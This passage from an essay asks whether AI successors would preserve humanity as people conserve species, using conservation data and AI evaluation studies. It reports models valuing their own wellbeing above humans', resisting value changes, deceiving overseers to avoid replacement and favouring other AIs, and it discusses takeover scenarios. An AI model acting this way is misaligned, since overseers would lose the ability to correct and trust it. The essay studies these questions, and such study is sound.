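Suppose AI successors used this rule to decide whether to keep a human reserve. In this example, which uses invented figures, they give humanity 50 points for distinctness and 10 for usefulness, and believe the reserve would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years from 10 to 90 per cent. The formula's numerator is then (50 + 10) × 0.8, or 48. Other projects that score at least 3 would use up their whole budget, so they drop anything that scores less.

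| What else the successors could do with the reserve's land and energy | Cost | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 4 | 12 | Keep it |
| Run some power stations | 12 | 4 | Keep it |
| Turn all of it into computers | 48 | 1 | Drop it |

The reserve fails once its cost passes 16. The people in it are as distinct as before and need protection just as much, but their land has become valuable for something else, as the Permian Basin was for oil and the seabed off American Samoa may be for minerals.

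The successors might keep a smaller reserve instead. If the original held five million people, a reserve one-twelfth the size would hold about 400,000 and might cost only 4, even in the last row. If this smaller reserve raised humanity's chance of survival from 10 to 70 per cent, it would score (50 + 10) × 0.6 / 4, or 9. The rule therefore favours keeping the small reserve and clearing the rest, and it gives no weight to the other 4.6 million people.

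One could change this by giving points for each person's life under U. That would favour a larger reserve, but a high enough cost could still outweigh it. In 1978, the Supreme Court instead refused to let courts put any price on the fish. Individual rights work in a similar way, because someone with a right to her home does not have to show that her living there is the best use of the land. But Congress allowed costs to be weighed again less than five months after the ruling, and people who relied on such rights would need AI successors to uphold them for longer than that.

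### Whether great wealth would make a reserve cheap

Some people think none of this applies to AI successors, because they would have so many resources. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Successors that could collect the rest might leave the planet to humans and give up very little. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might therefore spare people if it cared about them even slightly.

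Human conservation gives some support to the idea that wealth makes protection easier. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 study, estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on biodiversity in 2019, or about 0.15 per cent of its income. If AI successors gave up the same share of the Sun's light, it would be enough for more than three million Earths. Wealth has also made room for some animals. Wolves spread across Europe partly because modern farming produces more food on less land, and farmers gave up many hill pastures.

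Yudkowsky rejects the argument in a 2024 essay on why superintelligent AIs would not spare the Earth a little sunlight. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to about $77 of the roughly $170 billion that the French businessman Bernard Arnault had. Nobody can get $77 from Arnault merely by pointing out that he wouldn't miss it, because he would have to want to give it.

This is right, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano's argument, which starts from an AI that does care a little. Arnault also has many people asking him for $77, whereas there is only one humanity. Yudkowsky mainly disputes the assumption that AI systems would care about people at all, or in a way that people would welcome.

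*Financing Nature* also supports Yudkowsky's side. It estimated that protecting biodiversity properly would cost between $722 billion and $967 billion a year, around 1 per cent of the world's income. People could afford that but have not paid it. Growing wealth has not reliably made them more generous, either. In 1979 the committee refused to sacrifice a small fish for a dam. In 2026, when the American economy was more than three times as large after inflation, it exempted oil drilling around the last 51 Rice's whales.

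Whether wealth helps depends partly on what the successors want. In the example, they dropped anything that scored less than 3. If their other aims could be satisfied, a larger budget would let them fund things that scored lower, and the cut-off might fall until even the expensive reserve qualified. But if they wanted as much computation as possible, and each extra computer was worth as much to them as the last, the cut-off would never fall, and the Earth would still score too low however wealthy they became.

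Before AI successors could build in space, the land and energy that people used might be a large share of everything available, so a reserve would require the greatest sacrifice in the early decades. A later reserve that demanded less would not help people who had already lost their farms. Successors could leave the Earth alone in those decades and need not lose much by waiting. Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. That loss would be tiny for a single AI system with no rivals. If several systems were competing, though, one that left the Earth alone for a decade might lose everything to another that didn't. Each could then claim, as Hegseth did in 2026, that its security left it no choice.

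## Which species people save and which they eliminate

The snail darter had a law and a lawyer to defend it, but most species that people endanger have neither. The predictive version of the conservation precedent is the forecast that AI successors would treat humanity as people actually treat other species, so it also depends on what happens to species without such defenses.

### How many species are in trouble

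The International Union for Conservation of Nature's latest Red List, published on 3 December 2026, counts 50,633 of 180,090 assessed species as threatened with extinction, according to 5-tv.ru's *Земля вымирает*. The July edition counted 49,505 of 175,909, according to Down To Earth's *Desert rain frog, over half of molluscs pushed towards extinction*. The threatened share was 28 per cent in both editions, so the total rose mainly because biologists had assessed more species. They have named about two million species and assessed fewer than a tenth of them. Our World in Data's *Number of species evaluated for their level of extinction risk* notes that many fungi and single-celled organisms are not eligible for assessment.

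ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026) reports that 951 species were listed as extinct in July, including some that survive only in human care. The true number must be higher, because a species can disappear before anyone assesses it. The December edition of the Red List included the first worldwide assessment of freshwater molluscs, and news.at's *Rote Liste bedrohter Arten* reports that 4 per cent of the 5,586 species, or about 220 kinds of snail and mussel, were already extinct.

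Most losses stop short of extinction. Price (2026), in *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend*, reports that populations of thousands of vertebrate species fell by 73 per cent on average between 1970 and 2022. This figure comes from an index that takes a geometric average of proportional changes, so it does not measure the share of animals lost. If one population stayed at 10,000 and another fell from 100 to 1, the index would show a 90 per cent decline, although only about 1 per cent of the animals had gone.

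Conservation has made extinctions rarer. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites work by Friederike Bolam and colleagues, who asked experts which birds and mammals would have died out without help and estimated that extinction rates would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times higher. That is probably too low, since they counted only clear cases. In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues estimate that the Act has prevented about 291 extinctions. They work for a group that campaigns for strong enforcement of the Act, and any such figure depends on a guess about what would have happened without the Act.

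People have done much less to prevent the declines that lead to extinction. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* describes a study of land vertebrates that moved from one Red List category to another between 1980 and 2008. Only 68 of 928 genuine changes were improvements. Without conservation, the overall deterioration would have been at least one-fifth greater, not counting declines that conservationists slowed. This is a small effect compared with a threefold or fourfold one, and it suggests people are better at rescuing the last few members of a species than at keeping it common.

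Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, found the same pattern in more recent data. Since 1980, 1,220 amphibians, birds and mammals moved to a higher-risk category and 201 to a lower-risk one. Twenty-five went from the safest category to critically endangered, and none moved the other way. The categories are broad, so these counts miss smaller changes in both directions.

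A conservation success can still leave a species with very little of its former range. In July 2026 the numbat, a small Australian marsupial, moved from endangered to near threatened. Its numbers had risen from about 300 to between 2,000 and 3,000, but it occupies only 0.04 per cent of its former range, according to ABC Color. If people were confined to the same share of the world's land outside Antarctica, they would have a territory slightly larger than Costa Rica.

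### How often people try

In *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action*, Langhammer, Bull and colleagues (2024) combined 186 studies to test whether conservation works. The studies contained 665 trials, each comparing how fast biodiversity changed with and without conservation.

| What happened under conservation | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Biodiversity improved, and did better than without action | 45.4% |
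| It declined, but more slowly than without action | 20.6% |
| It improved, but less than without action | 11.6% |
| It declined, and did worse than without action | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |

Conservation helped in about two-thirds of trials. Some failures were accidents. In India, for example, people who pulled out an invasive alga spread it elsewhere. Langhammer and colleagues used only studies in English, and half of these came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Half the data sets covered less than five years. A more serious limit for forecasting is that somebody had acted in every trial, so we can't use the results to estimate how often people act.

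People often give no direct help even to the species closest to extinction in the two groups of animals they care about most, birds and mammals. *Inevitable fates?* identifies 147 bird and mammal species whose wild populations have fallen below 50 at some time since 1950. Of the 141 in the final analysis, 80 received some conservation attention, but only 51 got direct help such as predator control, extra food or captive breeding.

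*Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* finds that conservation measures are notably insufficient or absent for 58 per cent of threatened land species. Simkins and colleagues found no recorded action for 41 per cent of threatened animal species. Some of these animals may be receiving help that nobody has entered in a database.

Money is also short. Langhammer and colleagues put annual conservation spending at more than $121 billion, while Mongabay's *New study says conservation works providing hope for biodiversity efforts* (2024) cites estimates of $178 billion to $524 billion for an adequate global programme, which leaves a gap of roughly $57 billion to $400 billion a year. *Financing Nature* found a larger gap, partly because it included the cost of making farming and fishing less harmful. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the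 fallacy of conservation triage* argues that the world has more than enough wealth to save every threatened species, and *Prioritisation to prevent extinction* calls the level of funding a socio-political decision. If so, many species go without help because people would rather spend the money on something else. People also grant legal exemptions when protection becomes expensive.

### Favourites

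The money also goes mostly to a few favoured groups. In 2025 Benoit Guénard and colleagues reported on about 14,600 conservation projects that had received nearly $2 billion over 25 years. Vertebrates got 83 per cent of it, plants and invertebrates about 6.6 per cent each, and fungi and algae less than 0.2 per cent. Amphibians got under 3 per cent, although TSN's *Земля наближається до масового вимирання* reports that 41 per cent of them are threatened, compared with 11 per cent of birds. Large mammals make up about a third of threatened mammal species but received 86 per cent of the funding for mammals.

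Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman, who devised the ark formula, found in 1996 that an animal's size and whether it was a mammal or bird explained American government spending on it better than scientific considerations did. Beauty seems to influence even specialists. Martino Adamo and colleagues found in 2021 that botanists had published more about Alpine plants with tall stems and conspicuous flowers, especially blue ones, while a plant's rarity made no clear difference.

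People also tend to favor organisms that are more like humans. Aurélien Miralles and colleagues showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs drawn from 52 organisms, including plants and fungi. They asked whose feelings people could better understand and which of the two people would save from death. The more recently an organism had shared an ancestor with humans, the more often people tended to choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this selectivity in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* when they argue that the remaining horses survive because people like them.

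People's size, intelligence and attractiveness to one another are not good evidence that AI successors would like them. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz suggested in 1943 that we find big eyes and round heads appealing in animals because the same features prompt us to look after babies. An AI successor would have no babies, so it would find such features appealing only if it had acquired the preference from us or had some reason of its own. If it preferred things that resembled itself, its view of us would depend on which traits it compared. It might see us as similar because we shared its languages, but if it thought a thousand times faster than we do, we might seem almost inert to it, as trees do to us.

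Human tastes also change. Whalers hunted sei whales in the North Pacific until the 1970s. In 1970 an album of humpback whale song became an unexpected success and helped turn public opinion against whaling. The sei whale population has since roughly tripled, according to *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026). It is still 50 to 70 per cent smaller than in 1956, according to estimates given by news.at. If people could come to love whales within a generation, AI successors might come to love people, though they might also stop.

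Being liked doesn't always protect a species. A video of the desert rain frog's odd call spread across social media, and ABC Color reports that demand for the frogs as pets then grew. Conservationists usually choose between species, but AI successors could also choose among humans. If they preferred musicians to accountants, they could keep *Homo sapiens* going with musicians alone.

### Deliberate extinction

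People have also set out to exterminate some forms of life. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. Health workers traced and vaccinated the contacts of each case until the last natural infection in 1977, and few people regretted the loss of the virus. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold samples for research, and governments have repeatedly put off destroying them. Viruses may not count as living things, but the guinea worm, a parasite that can grow to a metre long under the skin, is an animal. A campaign has cut human cases from about 3.5 million in 1986 to fewer than 20 a year, and complete success would make the worm extinct.

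The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living mammals, including cattle, deer and sometimes people. From the 1950s, American scientists bred the flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and released them. A female usually mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she leaves no young. The entomologist Edward Knipling worked out how fast this would reduce a population. Let N be the number of females, with an equal number of fertile males, S the number of sterile males released in each generation, and R the number of times the population would otherwise multiply. Then

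Nₜ₊₁ = R × Nₜ × Nₜ/(Nₜ + S)

Suppose there are 1 million female flies, the population would otherwise grow fivefold each generation, and people release 9 million sterile males per generation. The number of females falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500 and 50, and then to none. The decline speeds up as the flies become rarer, because the ratio of sterile to fertile males rises each generation.

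By 2006 the campaign had cleared the fly from North and Central America. The fly survived in South America, and from 2023 it spread north again as far as Mexico. The method is relevant to the precedent because it can end a population without killing any of its members. Secretly adding contraceptives to the water of a human reserve could do the same.

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. Some researchers hope to stop it with a gene drive, a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of half. In 2018 Andrea Crisanti's team at Imperial College London reported on a drive that leaves female mosquitoes infertile if they carry two copies. Caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main carriers of malaria, collapsed within 7 to 11 generations.

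In a 2025 paper in *Science*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues considered whether people should ever use genome modification to make a species extinct. They discussed the screwworm, the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, and invasive rats and mice, and concluded that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. The case for eliminating the screwworm seems the most persuasive, since it lives by eating other animals alive. Rats and mice do their damage mainly where people have introduced them, so clearing them from an island would be enough. The mosquito might also be spared if researchers could alter it so that it no longer carried the malaria parasite.

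AI successors as cautious as the people who hesitate to eradicate the screwworm, a flesh-eating fly, would not exterminate even a dangerous humanity if they could make it harmless by milder means. But a successor concerned with suffering might also consider the harm we do to other animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after miserable lives, and by that measure we do far more harm than the screwworm. The cautious response would be to close the farms and spare the people. It is encouraging that some people would hesitate even over the screwworm, though the campaigns against smallpox and the guinea worm met very little hesitation.

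### Altering what is preserved

Some philosophers would alter wild species to reduce suffering. In *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020), Kyle Johannsen argues that people have a collective duty to help wild animals, including those whose suffering humans did not cause. He suggests that gene drives might one day change what predators eat. They might also reduce the number of young born to animals that have far more than can survive, such as cod, so that fewer die early. He considers reducing animals' capacity to suffer, but prefers to remove the causes of suffering. He opposes destroying habitats to prevent bad lives, because he thinks the duty not to harm is generally stronger than the duty to help. He also wants much more research before anyone intervenes.

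Clare Palmer replies that Johannsen needs stronger evidence for the claim that most wild animals have very bad lives, and that he undervalues wild nature. Nicolas Delon objects that Johannsen pays too little attention to animals' agency. Delon's objection matters more for humans, who could be comfortable by every measure and still have lost control of their lives.

People have already altered the animals they are fondest of. Dogs descend from ancient wolves and now number in the hundreds of millions, compared with a few hundred thousand wolves. Human affection has helped dogs become this numerous, but breeders who liked flat faces have produced pugs that struggle to breathe, and many dogs become distressed when left alone for a day.

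AI successors might be just as fond of people and make similar changes. They could remove our capacity for grief or breed us to be less quarrelsome, as Williams's aliens proposed to do by other means. After forty generations, there might be ten billion healthy, affectionate people who never wanted to leave home. The species would be doing well by Sandler and Crane's standards, though perhaps not by Frick's.

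Most parents would accept an alteration that protected their children from cancer, and people who chose it freely would have no complaint against the AI successors that offered it. Mosquitoes cannot accept or refuse a gene drive, so Johannsen has to decide for them. AI successors could ask us, but how humans treat animals gives them no example of doing so.

### One kind of mind

The record contains thousands of cases, but people are the preservers in all of them. Suppose a pollster wants to know how a country will vote and interviews 1,000 people in a single village. Neighbours tend to vote alike, so she has learnt much less than 1,000 interviews spread across the country would have told her. Statisticians estimate the effective size of such a sample as

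n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of interviews, and ρ measures how alike people in the same village are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.5, her 1,000 interviews give about as much information as two independent ones.

Human decisions about species come from many cultures, but from minds with the same evolutionary history, much as interviews can come from many households in one village. Nobody knows how strongly decisions made by the same kind of mind are correlated (ρ), because nobody has observed a second kind in the same position. AI systems that took their values from people would be more like another household in the same village than a household in a new one.

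Even in one place, people's treatment of other species can change over time. People reached New Zealand in about 1300 and within roughly two centuries had wiped out all nine species of moa, large flightless birds they hunted for food. Their descendants and later settlers now tunnel into cliffs to save a parrot. An observer in 1500 would have made a very different forecast of how people would treat other species from an observer today, and neither could know which period was typical of powerful minds.

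People have made sacrifices to save the kākāpō, a parrot they have no use for, which disproves the claim that powerful agents never make sacrifices for weaker creatures that are of no use to them. But one example doesn't show how likely AI successors would be to do the same.

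## Whether AI successors would have a conservation ethic

People's sacrifices for the kākāpō are a guide to how AI successors would treat humanity only if those AIs would also come to want to preserve other species. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online material for their book, they call the human preference for preserving nature a "weird contingent drive", meaning that people could easily have lacked it. They add that even an AI with this drive would probably not treat people well.

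### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues mainly that AI systems will end up with strange desires of their own, because human drives are only one way of getting things done. It points out that a chess program wins without feeling any drive to win, and predicts that a superintelligence will do science without feeling curious. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could manage a forest expertly without caring whether the forest lasted.

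The second argument supposes that an AI does acquire the human drive to conserve nature. People's other values affect how they care about nature; for example, they favour some species over others. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what people with perfect technology would do about the jewel wasp, whose larvae eat a living animal from the inside. Many would at least want to give the victim an anaesthetic, or have the wasp lay its eggs in plants. An AI might find some human states of mind as repellent as we find the wasp's way of feeding, and produce new humans without loneliness or without music.

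A wish to preserve a species doesn't protect its members from this sort of improvement, but other values can make the wish safer. Brazil's officials wait for uncontacted peoples to approach them because they respect people's choices, whereas biologists simply caught the last wild condors. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity and had the same respect for people's choices would have to ask people before removing their loneliness.

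The first argument is more serious, and it depends on where the human drive to conserve other species came from. An AI could not inherit that drive if people carry it only in their genes, but it might learn it if people taught it to one another.

### Where the human ethic came from

The American biologist E. O. Wilson proposed in *Biophilia* (1984) that people have an innate tendency to pay attention to living things and to seek their company. There is some evidence for this. In the same year, Roger Ulrich reported that among 46 patients recovering from gallbladder surgery in a Pennsylvania hospital, those whose windows faced trees went home after about 8.0 days on average, compared with 8.7 for those whose windows faced a brick wall. In 2022, Chia-chen Chang and colleagues estimated from a survey of 1,153 pairs of British twins that genes accounted for about 46 per cent of the differences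 in how strongly people felt about nature.

Yannick Joye and Andreas De Block objected in 2011 that Wilson's hypothesis is too vague to test, since its defenders count both a fear of snakes and a love of flowers as evidence for it. Liking trees is also different from wanting to prevent extinctions. Ulrich's patients, for example, would presumably have recovered just as well with a view of a common tree as with a view of an endangered one.

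Deliberate conservation seems to be rare in small-scale societies. In a 2000 review of the evidence, the anthropologists Eric Alden Smith and Mark Wishnie counted a practice as conservation only if it prevented environmental damage and people had designed it to do so. Many groups have practices that prevent damage but weren't designed to. For example, a forest may be full of monkeys because there are few hunters, or because the hunters move on when game gets scarce. Michael Alvard found that Piro hunters in Peru did not spare the species most vulnerable to overhunting. Smith and Wishnie think restraint benefits people only under demanding conditions: they have to care enough about later harvests, notice what their hunting does, and be able to stop their neighbours from taking whatever they leave.

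Some people did protect useless animals long ago. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict listing animals that nobody was allowed to kill, including parrots, bats, queen ants and all four-footed animals that were neither useful nor edible. But the edict was a ban on killing, not an attempt to prevent extinction, which nobody could try to prevent before knowing that it happened. That was not widely accepted until around 1800, when the French naturalist Georges Cuvier used mammoth bones to convince most of his colleagues. Thomas Jefferson had thought that mammoths might still be living in the American West. Britain passed a law to protect seabirds in 1869, about a century before the US Endangered Species Act.

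Attitudes are still changing. Kelly George and colleagues repeated a 1978 survey in 2014 and found that the share of Americans with a positive view of wolves had grown by 42 per cent, and of coyotes by 47 per cent. Genetic change cannot explain such a large shift in 36 years. Michael Manfredo and colleagues, who have surveyed Americans' values about wildlife, connect such changes with city life, education and higher incomes.

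This history supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the ethic is contingent, but it weakens their inference that AI is unlikely to share it. If people acquired the ethic from books, films, laws and schools, then the material AI systems learn from contains a record of it. AI systems can learn even highly contingent things, as their fluency in English shows.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI could talk like a conservationist without wanting what a conservationist wants. The books and films also influenced people who could already grow fond of an animal. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace morality to the care that mammals give their young, which gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They think that training an AI on human approval cannot produce real morality, and that developers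 should try to build self-awareness and empathy into it. If they are right, an AI could learn conservationists' conclusions from text without acquiring the feelings that lead people to act on them.

### What language models say

Language models, AI systems trained on huge quantities of human writing, give answers that express some environmental opinions. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put 17 questions from a German national survey to 31 models, covering feelings and thoughts about environmental problems. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both counts, and only four scored below on both. But the models' answers shifted towards the user's views, so the same model could sound greener to a campaigner than to a finance director.

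Language models' answers about animals follow human custom, including its inconsistencies. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often than for meat, as many Western people do. In a separate test, four models usually continued a sentence about killing or eating a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95 per cent of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) finds that models' information about threatened species similarly reflects conservationists' preference for charismatic mammals.

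Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked seven models whom they would rescue. If one boat held a human and the other held 100 dogs or pigs, the models nearly always saved the human, and they favoured humans more strongly than American adults did. The models did not consistently favour humans in the next test, in which a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one. When the two had equal mental abilities, every model was indifferent between them. When the chimpanzee was more able, five of the seven preferred to save it, whereas people chose the human every time.

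Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models give more weight to mental ability than to species. They warn that the questions themselves drew attention to ability and that the tests may have appeared in the models' training data. But if AI successors still gave more weight to mental ability, they would rescue one of their own before a human for the same reason that today's models rescue a human before a pig.

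*Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for preferences that models might not state when asked. In its experiment, 23 models repeatedly chose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. Larger models chose more consistently. Their choices also resembled one another more, probably because developers train them on much of the same text, so agreement among a dozen models about the value of humanity should not be counted as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. The choices of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

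Larger models in the same study were also more opposed to having their values changed. This could help people if AI systems learnt to value humanity early on. But systems that had learnt to disregard people would presumably be just as hard to correct.

### What they do when mercy has a price

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that most tests of AI attitudes to animals record what models write, without showing whether they would act on it. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the route, a model could drive over it without penalty or steer round it, which usually took two units of fuel. Every tractor carried enough fuel to spare all the animals. The models avoided rocks almost perfectly, so they understood the controls.

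One version of the instructions told the models their team would score points for deliveries, teamwork and morality, without saying what counted as moral. The other version left out morality. The results below are for the six models that reason in writing before answering and gave comparable results in both versions.

| Model | Animals run over when morality counted | When nobody mentioned morality |
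|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |

The models evidently recognized that running over a pig was wrong. In the version without morality, DeepSeek V3.1's reasoning raised the question of whether it was supposed to avoid the animals, noted that the instructions mentioned no penalty, and the model drove on. Other wording also had an effect. In the version with morality, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 per cent to 18 per cent.

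Two further results bear on a human remnant. All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, and Brazilek and colleagues suspect that this is partly because farm animals are worth money, whereas a human remnant would not be. The fuel needed for a detour also affected some models' choices more than others'. As it rose from one unit to eight, Claude Sonnet 5 went from running over 17 per cent of the animals to 39 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95 per cent at eight units.

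Most of the researchers belong to a group called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, but they scored the game by counting dead animals, which leaves little room for bias. A greater worry is that a model that thought the shift was only a simulation might reasonably see no harm in killing a pig, even though the researchers instructed the models to act as though it were real.

Training may make such concern more resistant to pressure. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models decisions in which one option would do irreversible harm, under pressure that rose in six steps from neutral wording to quotas and threats of being switched off. Averaged over the steps, an ordinary open model chose the harmful option about 25 per cent of the time, though the rate was presumably much higher under the strongest pressure. Versions with extra training on how people, ecosystems and AI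 depend on one another chose it between 0.4 and 8.6 per cent of the time. Oddly, of these, the version with the most intensive training chose it most often. An instruction to talk green and act pragmatically raised the ordinary model's rate to 97 per cent, but the most resistant version's rate rose only to about 7 per cent.

In discussing related work, *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) reports that about twenty widely used models expressed strong concern for nature but failed most of the irreversible scenarios under pressure. Similar training on texts without the ecological content did not help. Northen and Wang keep their scenarios secret so that models can't be trained on them, which also makes their results harder for others to check.

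Tests with human lives at stake give similar results. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed models in 150 simulated emergencies and moral conflicts, each lasting several turns. When an AI had to destroy itself to prevent an explosion that endangered workers, the eight models in the text-only version put people first in 75 to 90 per cent of cases. The range fell to 40–74 per cent when an AI had to divide scarce power between industry and homes where people's lives depended on it, and to 10–52 per cent when an AI could avoid replacement by deceiving its overseers. Another AI model judged the results, and the models tested are no longer the most capable. But the choice between industry and homes is close to the one AI successors would face if people's land were useful for power stations.

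None of these experiments involves preserving a species, but they do suggest that an AI can learn from people to care about weaker creatures and still drop that concern when its task conflicts with it. AI successors would choose their own tasks, so how models behave on assigned tasks is limited evidence of what successors would choose.

### Whether intelligence leads to morality

AI successors might not need to be taught a conservation ethic if clear thinking leads to it. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can take people further than they meant to go. Someone who has to justify her conduct to her own group needs reasons that the others can accept. She may then notice that the same reasons apply to foreigners, and later to animals. A mind that reasoned better than we do might extend its moral concern further.

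Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant planner could therefore devote itself to counting grains of sand, and it could destroy people without hating them. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, Bostrom notes that human beings consist of "useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)".

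Bostrom allows that there may be moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being. His orthogonality thesis could still hold, because a mind might be excellent at planning but lack the ability to grasp those truths. A superintelligence might also fully understand what people call wrong and, like DeepSeek with the pig, see it as irrelevant to its own aims.

The tractor game provides a small test of the two views. With morality among the scored aims, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran over 94 per cent of the animals when it had to answer at once and 4.5 per cent when it could reason first. When nobody had mentioned morality, reasoning lowered the rate only from 100 per cent to 98. Across the nine models, the more capable ones did not consistently spare more animals. These results fit Bostrom's view, since reasoning served whatever aim the model already had. But the game tests Singer's view only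 weakly because the reasoning was brief, and a mind that could examine its own aims for years might still change them.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom himself thought an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. He compares humans under superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves. Zeng and colleagues reply that people can still shape the machines, an influence gorillas never had over human behaviour.

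Even if Singer is right that reasoning leads to equal concern for every being that can suffer, such concern is not a conservation ethic. An AI that held it might treat living people well and not mind if they were the last humans.

### Van Belle's eight principles

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) tries to guess what morality a sentient artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have. He proposes eight principles and rates his confidence in each, but he calls the ratings subjective and says that no empirical evidence supports the principles.

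| Principle | What a superintelligence would do | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | Treat weaker beings as it hopes its own successors will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | Become kinder and fairer as its consciousness grows, and conserve weaker species | Low |
| Moral acuity | Draw finer distinctions, for example between good and bad individuals | High |
| Increasing diversity | Differ from other superintelligences more than people differ from one another | High |
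| Insurance | Keep other species in case they have qualities it cannot reproduce | High |
| Precaution | Protect beings that might be sentient | High |
| Bloodline | Favour its parents and offspring | Low |
| Gradualism | Give less to beings it considers less sentient, and put its own needs first | High |

Only two of the principles mention keeping species in existence. Van Belle has little confidence in the first, increasing morality, because power can corrupt and an ASI might become more powerful without becoming more conscious. The second, the insurance principle, gives humanity only instrumental value. An AI could satisfy it by keeping a small population, or no one at all once it could reproduce whatever it found special about people.

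Recurprocity is the most original of the eight, and people can test it on themselves. Many people now expect AI systems to surpass them, which gives them the same motive to set a good example, but there is little sign that this has led them to treat pigs better. The motive would be even weaker for an AI that could design its successors, since it could give them the values it wanted without setting an example.

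Precaution and moral acuity would protect individuals, but an AI that applied them might spare a kind person or avoid causing pain without having a view on whether humanity should continue. If superintelligences differ as widely as Van Belle expects, people's fate would depend on which ones held power. Gradualism counts against people, and it has the most support in evidence from current models. Besides the rescue tests, Van Belle cites a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which models put preserving other AI models above what people wanted.

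Van Belle also assumes that an ASI will have moral beliefs and act on them, which is much of what Yudkowsky and Soares deny. His list is therefore more useful for working out what different moral outlooks would mean for people than for predicting which one AI successors would have.

### Whether a contingent ethic is less justified

If people could easily have lacked any wish to preserve species, AI successors would be less likely to have that wish, unless they learnt it from us. This would not show that the wish is mistaken, just as the chemistry a woman knows is still true even if she learnt it only because her village happened to get a good teacher.

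A chemist can test her beliefs about chemistry in a laboratory, but nobody can test the value of a rare tree that way. G. A. Cohen, who defended keeping existing valuable things, worried about how his education had shaped his own beliefs. He had studied philosophy at Oxford, where most students came to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth that most students at Harvard came to reject. Both groups knew the arguments. Cohen did not conclude that he was wrong, but he thought it should trouble him that he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard.

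The worry affects some reasons for conservation more than others. The case for valuing species for their own sake relies heavily on our reaction when lightning destroys the last tree of its kind. If evolution or upbringing would have given us that reaction whether or not anything bad had happened, the reaction is weak evidence that something bad did. Someone could raise the same objection to our belief that pain is bad, but a person in pain has better evidence for that belief from the experience itself. The case for sparing people suffering is therefore more secure than the case for keeping humanity going for its own sake. However, an AI that had never felt pain would have to rely on human reports that pain is bad.

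Whether AI successors are likely to have a conservation ethic is a separate question from whether that ethic is justified only if moral reasons apply to agents regardless of what they already care about. Even then, AI systems' conclusions could become evidence about whether the ethic is justified. If a mind with a quite different history thought carefully about extinction and saw nothing bad in it, people would have some reason to doubt their own reaction, while if it agreed with them, they would have some reason for confidence. Today's language models cannot provide much evidence either way, because they learnt what to say about extinction from humans.
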